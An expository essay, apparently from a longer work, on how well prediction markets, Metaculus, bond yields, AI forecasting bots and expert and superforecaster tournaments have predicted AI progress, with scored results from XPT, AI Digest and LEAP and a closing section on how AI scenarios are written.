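Polymarket, like Kalshi, uses real money, but it runs on a blockchain and lets people in most of the world trade under pseudonyms. On Manifold, traders bet a play currency called mana. They give up no investment income while they wait for a question to resolve, though they can't use that mana for other bets. They also have less to gain from careful research.

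Metaculus collects forecasts from its members instead of having them trade. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the median of their probabilities and gives recent forecasts more weight. For a numerical question, it averages their full probability distributions, much as AI Impacts does with its survey answers. A rich trader can move a market alone, but a Metaculus member with excellent information gets no more weight than anyone else who forecast at the same time. She can have more influence only by persuading other members in the comments. On questions that have closed, the community's pooled forecast has ranked among the ten best entries on the site's own leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016, ahead of nearly all the individuals who contributed to it.

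### Accuracy by time to resolution

The largest study of real-money calibration is Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which covers 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. Le fits a line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

If a is zero and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so that likely events are too cheap and unlikely ones too expensive. With a set to zero, Le's slopes for Kalshi imply these frequencies for events priced at 70 cents:

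| Category | 1–2 days before | 1 week to 1 month before | More than 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| Crypto | 74% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 67% | 77% | 73% |
| Weather | 69% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 72% | 69% |

More than a month ahead, prices were too close to 50 cents in every category except entertainment. Political prices were too close to 50 cents at almost every time horizon, on both Polymarket and Kalshi. On Kalshi, large political trades were further off than small ones, which is surprising because people with good information have reason to trade more. Le could not firmly establish the same pattern on Polymarket. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in slopes between groups of trades is statistical noise, so small differences in the table mean little.

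Older data show the same bias. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, examined 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange from the 2000s. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents 87.4% of the time. For political events, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

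Market operators and enthusiasts often cite much better accuracy scores. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis of 7,661 markets, reports a Brier score of 0.025, where 0 is perfect. But a perfectly calibrated market would get the same score if every contract cost either 2.6 or 97.4 cents, so the result may reflect easy questions, or prices taken when the answer was nearly known, more than forecasting skill. The analysis also found that calibration improved closer to resolution.

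None of this evidence covers the time horizons that matter for long-run AI forecasts. Le's longest-horizon group combines everything beyond one month, and the longest Intrade market lasted 649 days. None of Le's six categories is technology. The evidence therefore can't show whether a ten-year AI contract would be well calibrated, and theory gives reasons to doubt it.

### Why a wrong price can last for years

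A trader who buys a contract has to wait for the exchange to pay. Let q be the true probability of the event, r the yearly return she could earn elsewhere, and T the wait in years. A dollar in T years is worth 1/(1 + r)^T today, so a "yes" contract, which pays $1 if the event happens, is worth q/(1 + r)^T to her. She gains by buying it only if the price is below that. The "no" contract is worth (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T and costs 1 minus the "yes" price, so she gains by buying it only if the "yes" price is above 1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T. Between these limits, even a trader who knows the true probability can't profit by buying either contract.

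At a 4% return, the limits are as follows:

| Years to wait | Band for a 2% event | Band for a 50% event | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9–5.8 cents | 48.1–51.9 cents | 3.8 cents |
| 5 | 1.6–19.5 cents | 41.1–58.9 cents | 17.8 cents |
| 10 | 1.4–33.8 cents | 33.8–66.2 cents | 32.4 cents |
| 20 | 0.9–55.3 cents | 22.8–77.2 cents | 54.4 cents |

The width of the band, 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T, is the same for every probability. For an unlikely event, almost all of the band lies above the true probability. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 30 cents with ten years to go. Someone who bets against the event puts up 70 cents and can expect 98 cents back, a return of about 3.4% a year, which is less than a safe bond paying 4%.

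The band gives the range in which a price can stay, and Page and Clemen explain which way the price tends to move. Betting on the favourite costs more, so waiting discourages buyers of the favourite more than it discourages people betting against it. Under fairly general assumptions about traders' beliefs, this pushes prices towards 50 cents, the bias they found on Intrade. Their data can't show that waiting is the only cause. Traders may overrate small chances, and a population of the kind Manski describes would produce the same bias without any delay. Waiting also doesn't explain why political markets did so much worse than others.

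The model has two other weaknesses. It implies that nobody would pay more than 1/(1 + r)^T, or about 68 cents at ten years, even for a contract that is certain to pay out. But traders on Intrade paid more than the model allows for near-certain events. Page and Clemen suggest that some of them enjoyed gambling or wanted to send a message through the price. The model also assumes that traders hold their contracts to the end, though they can sell at any time. Someone who bets against the 30-cent contract and sees it fall to 10 cents within a year has made a good return. But she is then predicting what other traders will do next year, and she may be wrong about that even if she is right about the event.

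### Paying traders to wait

Exchanges can narrow the band by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025 (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). Both pay roughly what a savings account or a short-term government bond would.

Suppose an exchange pays yearly interest at rate i on the market value of a position, the price doesn't change, and the trader invests the interest elsewhere at r. The term (1 + r)^T in both limits then becomes 1 + (1 − i/r)((1 + r)^T − 1). If i equals r, this term is 1 and the band disappears. With r at 4% and i at 3%, the ten-year band for a 2% event narrows from 1.4–33.8 cents to 1.8–12.5 cents. A trader who expects 7% from shares and gets 4% from the exchange would still not trade at any price between 1.4 and 30.7 cents.

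Maresca points out that the interest is also less reliable than a bond's. The exchange calculates it on the current price, so if a trader buys $500 worth of contracts and the price halves, she earns interest on only $250 and can still lose her whole stake.

Hardly any long contracts with interest have been settled yet, so Maresca tested the policy on simulated traders powered by large language models. Their markets lasted either four days or two years, with or without interest. Without interest, the traders put 74.9% of their wealth into the four-day market but only 16.9% into the two-year market. Interest raised the two-year share to 61.6%. It also removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy caused by the longer wait. That loss was small, since the longer wait shifted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in theory and 4.7 to 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data.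 Maresca suggests that earlier work may have overstated the problem. The simulated traders may also have been more patient and rational than human ones, and two years is a short wait by the standards of AGI forecasts.

### Thin markets, interested traders and worthless winnings

Many markets have little trading. The median Kalshi market in Le's data had 47 trades in total, so its price might reflect the opinions of a handful of people. Sarma and colleagues add that traders with a stake in AI companies may want to move a price to influence public expectations, and that long-run markets with little trading are especially vulnerable to manipulation by anyone with enough money.

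The evidence on manipulation is mixed. Page and Clemen cite a model in which manipulators improve prices by attracting traders who profit from betting against them, and several experiments in which prices held up. They also cite a successful manipulation of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange for election contracts. The reassuring cases depend on someone having a reason to trade against the manipulator. In a ten-year market, if a manipulator pushes the price of an event with a 2% probability to 30 cents, the price is still inside the band where correcting it would earn less than a bond.

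Another problem is that a dollar may not be worth the same in every future. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets. That is reasonable for a football match and wrong for AGI. Suppose all traders agree on the probability q, and a dollar is worth v₁ to them if the event happens and v₀ if it doesn't. Leaving aside the waiting time, the price is then

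π = qv₁ / (qv₁ + (1 − q)v₀)

In a contract on human extinction, v₁ is zero because no winner could collect, so the price is zero whatever the traders believe. Sempere describes the same difficulty for good outcomes. If AI makes everyone immensely rich, an extra dollar matters little, so a question about whether this will happen rewards people for answering "no". If the chance is 50% and a dollar would be worth a tenth as much afterwards, the contract costs about 9 cents. The price can also be too high. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs would value a dollar more in that future and might buy a contract on it as insurance. If a dollar were worth twice as much to them then, a contract on an event with a 50% chance would cost 67 cents.

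### Two Metaculus questions about AGI

Forecasters on Metaculus don't tie up any money, so these distortions largely disappear. They still need resolution criteria, the written rule that decides how a question is settled, and no simple test settles whether AGI has arrived. Metaculus has two well-known questions on the subject. Each requires a single system, not a collection of separate programs, to pass four tests:

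| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test (passing for human in conversation) of the kind set for the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad multiple-choice exam |
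| Mathematics or programming | A 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% of interview-level problems in a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Other | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from instructions written for people |
| Median, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

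Neither list covers jobs, science or the economy. A system could pass all four tests in either column and still be unable to do most cognitive work, so, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the dates are probably too early as forecasts of AGI.

Criteria can also make a date too late. The SAT condition requires that the system saw fewer than ten such exams in training, which the developer of a model trained on much of the internet could hardly prove. The Loebner Prize has stopped running, and few companies have a reason to test their best model on a 1980s Atari game. So the median of August 2028 partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to run the tests and convince Metaculus that they count. The robotics requirement may also delay the other date, because a system that outperforms every lawyer and programmer would still fail if it couldn't assemble the model car.

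The history of the forecasts is more useful than their exact values. In July 2026 the pooled date for general AI was still close to its early-2026 value of about 2033, down from about 2070 in 2020. The test stayed broadly the same, so its definition can't explain a shift this large. The shift shows how unstable the forecasts were. If the 2026 forecasters are about right, the 2020 forecasters were wrong by decades, and the method doesn't guarantee that the later group has done better.

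Real-money exchanges face the same choice between a question they can settle and the question people care about. An exchange could easily settle a contract on whether OpenAI announces AGI by a given date, since a press release would be enough. But traders would then be betting on what the company will say, which depends partly on its legal and commercial interests.

### Interest rates as an indirect forecast

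Investors who never trade an AGI contract still reveal something about their expectations when they save and borrow. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, an argument that they first made public in 2023. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. In both cases lenders will demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In a standard model,

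r = δ + h + γg

where δ measures impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

With δ = 1%, γ = 1, growth of 1.5% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 2.5%. If everyone became sure that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, the rate would be 11%. If they instead expected growth to stay at 1.5% but saw a 3% yearly risk of extinction, the rate would be 5.5%. Long-term real rates in rich countries have been far below 11%, and Chow and his co-authors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within the next few decades.

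Using interest rates to forecast AI's effects avoids some of the problems with prediction markets. The bond market is enormous and hard to manipulate, and investors trade thirty-year bonds every day. No one has to write resolution criteria. An expected catastrophe also raises interest rates, rather than making the contract worthless, because people who doubt they will live to be repaid don't want to lend.

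But interest rates rise much only if many investors are fairly confident that explosive growth is coming. If investors see a 20% chance that 10% growth starts at once and an 80% chance of 1.5% growth, the thirty-year rate in the same model is about 3.2%, only 0.7 percentage points above normal. The slow-growth future has the larger effect on the rate because a bond's payout is worth more to its owner when growth is slow. Changes in government debt, central-bank policy or the age of the population could easily hide a difference of that size. Low rates are therefore good evidence against a consensus that explosive growth is near, but investors could still see a one-in-five chance of it.

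A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push up rates whether or not the data centres ever produce AGI. Sarma and colleagues treat the spending itself as an implicit forecast, but a weak one. The companies that spend the most also make the boldest claims, and each may be spending mainly because it fears falling behind the others.

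Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct link in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They measured US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was more likely, yields should have risen. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, the drop means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or saw extreme outcomes, good and bad, as less likely.

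Bond prices react to surprises, so an impressive model could still lower yields if investors had expected something better. Those two years also had few major releases, and other economic news came out in the same weeks.

The deeper objection is that investors may be wrong. A minority who expect AGI soon could bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds short, but they would have to finance the position until other investors agreed with them. Traders in prediction markets face the same problem with long-horizon questions, though the bond market is much larger.

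### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments that compare AI forecasters with its best human ones. In the round from January to April 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus scores each question as 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probabilities each team gave to the actual outcome. The bots averaged −1.25, so the professionals' probabilities for the actual outcome were about 1% higher in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03, a difference of about 22%. The 2026 gap was not statistically significant, but nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

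These bots search the news, run several models and combine the results, which seems to matter a great deal. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models only the text of Polymarket questions. On questions that closed after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall frequency of "yes" as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.216. Newer versions of Claude did no better than older ones. The experiment doesn't show how the models compare with market prices, and the models couldn't do the research that the best bots rely on.

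Some AI forecasting systems already trade on prediction markets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (mid-2026) reports a founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't think he could repeat it, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals were competing for the rest. The story is unverified, but his explanation is plausible. A person may need hours to find and study one mispriced contract with room for only a few thousand dollars, while an AI can examine hundreds of contracts a week.

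If so, prices should improve most in small markets that close soon, and the biases in Le's data, which end in December 2025, may already be shrinking. But bots may make similar mistakes, and a market is useful partly because its traders know different things and make different mistakes. Li and colleagues found that different models' errors were strongly correlated on questions from after June 2025, at 0.62 on average, and Metaculus found that adding more bots to a team stopped helping at about ten. A price set by a thousand bots that run on a few similar models could look like a broad consensus but reflect only a few independent opinions.

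The value of AI forecasters at long range is much less clear. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two of them whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. One of the AI estimates took five minutes and cost $8. The agreement shows that a machine can cheaply reproduce a skilled person's forecast, but nobody will know for years whether any of the three was right. The same systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander didn't accept those estimates because he thought such an event was unlike anything the systems had been tested on.

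Better forecasting also doesn't remove the cost of tying up money until a contract resolves. Unless the exchange pays interest, the owner of even a perfectly accurate AI trader would earn more from a bond than from correcting a price inside the band on a ten-year contract.

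## How experts, superforecasters and AI enthusiasts did on questions now settled

Enough AI forecasts can now be checked to compare different groups of forecasters on the same questions. One comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) scores the forecasts on them.

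### AI progress in the 2022 tournament

Three of the settled questions concerned AI's scores on benchmarks, or standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

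| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For an event that happened, the Brier score of a single forecast is (p − 1)². The superforecasters therefore score (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 on the olympiad question, and the experts score (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1, and they differ little even though the experts gave the event almost four times the probability. The logarithmic scores are further apart, at 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the experts.

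One surprise proves little, since unlikely events do happen, but four are harder to dismiss. The chance of all four outcomes happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters' probabilities imply a joint chance of at most 2.3%, and the experts' at most 8.6%. If the outcomes were independent, the chances would be about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 500, but they were related because the same advances in language models improved all four results.

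### Climate technology and simple rules

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

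The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Over all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

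The institute also compared forecasters with two simple rules, the kind of baseline Muehlhauser had found missing from most long-range exercises. One rule predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A "no change" forecast would have been badly wrong on the four AI questions, so its good overall score does not justify using it for AI.

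Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that the median may have been slightly better than a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation. A median helps when people make different mistakes, because high and low guesses offset each other, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the group shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

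### What AI enthusiasts expected for 2025

A later survey recruited people who already expected rapid progress. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, invited its newsletter readers and X followers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, analysed the answers from 421 people. Of these, 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half of all participants expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

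For the risk ratings below, the forecast is the median probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models are. The figures in brackets include results for o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024 while the survey was open.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
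| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% for a rise to medium | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% for a rise to high | Yes |
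| Persuasion risk | Medium | 40% for a rise to high | Category removed |
| Model autonomy risk | Low | 65% for a rise to medium | Yes |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with the clear exception of Cybench. Some participants doubted that companies would publish high scores on a test of hacking ability, because doing so would invite scrutiny. Others thought the tasks were hard and did not extend the existing trend. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because participants expected companies to tune their models for a test that appeared often in their announcements.

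The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and these errors almost cancelled out when the two groups were combined. The later group also had a misleading starting point, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while Epoch AI's highest score for the same model was 18.7%.

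Some of the outcomes are uncertain. The final RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from the start and end of that year are not fully comparable.

On the three risk questions that could be settled, the median probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The largest error was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "high" level applied if a model helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it helped someone with basic training create a known kind. Many participants thought the first unlikely, which Epoch AI believes was right, but they underestimated how much a model could help people with little training. The answers also depended partly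 on OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question about persuasion could not be settled.

### The revenue error

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, did only slightly better. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she predicted about $17 billion, probably by multiplying the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected.

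That starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the three companies' combined revenue rate at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, not $4.7 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. So the old figure could explain about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest came from faster growth than forecast, as revenue multiplied by about 4.8 in a single year.

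Participants could also give an 80% interval, a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the true value, which is very good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did. The hundreds of benchmark intervals were all tested against the same five outcomes, so they provide far less evidence of calibration than hundreds of separate questions would.

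Epoch AI suggests that people forecast benchmark scores better than AI's effects in the world because they had more past data on the scores. The survey can't show that enthusiasts are better forecasters than the XPT participants, because the enthusiasts forecast only one year ahead and answered two years later, after ChatGPT and its successors had made rapid progress much easier to see.

### Early results from LEAP

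A few forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel can already be checked. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute will settle the 2026 question at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

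A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that this result is weaker than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems and 33% means five of them. When the survey opened, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score by any model, so a lucky result from any one of them could raise it. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but their error would have been small if the best model had missed a few more problems.

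LEAP's other early check uses a measure from the research group METR called the time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In the wave that opened on April 20, 2026, panelists forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year, from a starting value of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast for December and less than half an hour below those of the experts and superforecasters.

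The experts' forecast looks like a continuation of the old trend. A rise from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 hours on December 31 means a doubling about every seven months. METR's time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra, who now works at METR. The forecast would have been reasonable if that pace had continued and 1.5 hours had still been the right starting point, but one new measurement already showed nearly all the growth that experts had expected over eight months.

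Cotra's own forecast went out of date almost as quickly. On January 14, 2026, when the record was about five hours, she predicted a 24-hour time horizon at 50% success by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. She doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure the true time horizon through the end of the year. If it can't, her first forecast may turn out too low by an amount no one can measure.

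### Which errors have a consistent direction

Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, including in contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, which Sarma and colleagues describe. Scores on MATH and other tests were far above what most forecasters considered likely. Superforecasters from the platform Hypermind were the furthest off, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine-learning researchers had improved. Metaculus members and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated.

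Superforecasters were more cautious than experts in both Steinhardt's contests and the XPT. This fits Sempere's suspicion that short-range questions teach forecasters to expect slow change. But in LEAP's spring 2026 wave, the median superforecaster expected an AI that completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected one by 2030. Adjusting for superforecasters' caution by a fixed amount based on their 2022 results could now overcorrect.

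People who already expect rapid progress do not share this bias. Some of their forecasts in the AI Digest survey were too high and others too low, and some of the best-known forecasters were too optimistic about benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they predicted faster progress than occurred. Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

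Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have not erred consistently in one direction so far. Many people believe that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be, but Cotra notes that her 2025 results showed the reverse. The participants as a whole underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Two quantities over one year are too little evidence for a general rule, and revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which may be quite different from what it adds to the economy.

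Even a consistent error on benchmarks doesn't show that AGI forecasts are too late by a similar amount. RE-Bench tasks, for example, have clear goals and quick feedback, while AI research at a company involves huge codebases and many projects at once. An expert could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right about when AGI will arrive, if high scores turn out to be weak evidence that AI can do the rest of the work.

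### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

The XPT's organisers hoped that results on short-run questions would help settle disagreements about long-run ones. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not change either group's views much. If the most accurate forecasters had clearly favoured one group's view, outsiders would have had a reason to prefer it.

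The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The XPT's short-run accuracy results therefore don't support either the view that AI is very dangerous or the view that the danger is tiny.

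This result concerns what accurate forecasters believe, so it can't show whether they are right. Skill on short-run questions might still help a great deal with questions about 2100, but nobody will know until those questions resolve. The test could also have missed a modest relationship. If lasting skill explained only a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy and luck explained the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.15, roughly the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people. The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI, hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and skill in one subject may not help with another.

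On the four AI questions alone, the experts did better, and they were also the more worried group. This is some reason to take their views on the speed of AI progress more seriously. It is much weaker support for their views on extinction, which also depend on whether people could control very capable AI and how they would respond to early warnings.

The AI Digest survey gives a similar result for timelines. On the five benchmarks, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 had an average forecasting score of −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39), and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Participants who expected HLMI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark results, but progress was faster than the median forecast on some benchmarks and slower on others, so neither group gained a clear advantage.

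More fundamentally, one year of benchmark results can't settle the matter because forecasters can disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. This is part of the disagreement between Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects it to take decades. They could predict the same score and draw opposite conclusions from it. The survey also included few people with timelines as long as Erdil's. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group still expected it by 2040.

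The only evidence about forecasting skill over several decades comes from subjects other than AI. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study of nuclear weapons and borders by Tetlock and colleagues, scores forecasters by AUC, the chance that they gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. On the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' lead grew with the length of the forecast. Border changes were harder for everyone to forecast, and even the five-year forecasts scored only 0.86.

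So an advantage in short-range forecasting can persist at longer range, at least in a subject where specialists understand the slow causes of change. That is mildly encouraging for AI experts, but the comparison has limits. Tetlock and colleagues admit that it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to become a nuclear power. The AUC also measures only the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster whose probabilities were all ten times too low could still score 1. This matters for AGI because the main disagreement is over when it will arrive.

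Luck also matters, because forecasts can be scored against only one course of history. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if some events had turned out differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Tetlock's earlier work on political forecasts resembles the XPT more closely. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and they also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past rates on subjects such as changes of leader and economic growth. People sometimes cite this work as evidence that expert accuracy declines towards chance five years out. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller decline than that claim had led him to expect. The "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's work mostly covered three to five years, about the same as the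 XPT questions settled so far, so neither set is much evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2050 are.

The next large group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, leaving the disagreement almost unchanged from 2022.

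## How AI scenarios are written

Surveys and prediction markets produce dates and probabilities for an outcome, but they don't describe the events that would lead to it. Scenario writers describe those events, usually in one of two ways. Some start from the present and write a single future, making each period their best guess at what would follow from the last. Others, often planners advising governments, choose a few important uncertainties and build several contrasting futures around them. They test policies against these futures without assigning a probability to each future.

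### One year at a time

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote an imagined history of 2022. He then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued in the same way to 2026. He wanted to avoid the usual storytelling method of choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, because real events don't happen that way. He also thought that debates about AI were too abstract, and that even the best existing stories about AI disasters lacked dates and numbers.

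Each year therefore depends on the ones before it. In the 2025 entry, AI learns to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts. Developers do this by building a large pre-trained model into a bigger system and training the whole system by trial and error. In 2026 they use the same technology to make AI assistants that finally work.

Some entries are based on outside numbers. In Kokotajlo's scenario, training a very large model by 2025 takes a tenth of the computing power it took in 2020, and computing power costs a tenth as much, so a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. He took these trends from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra and assumed somewhat faster progress than she did. Other entries had much less support. For example, he wrote that most Americans would get their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. After Katja Grace of AI Impacts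 objected, he added a note that this was probably an exaggeration.

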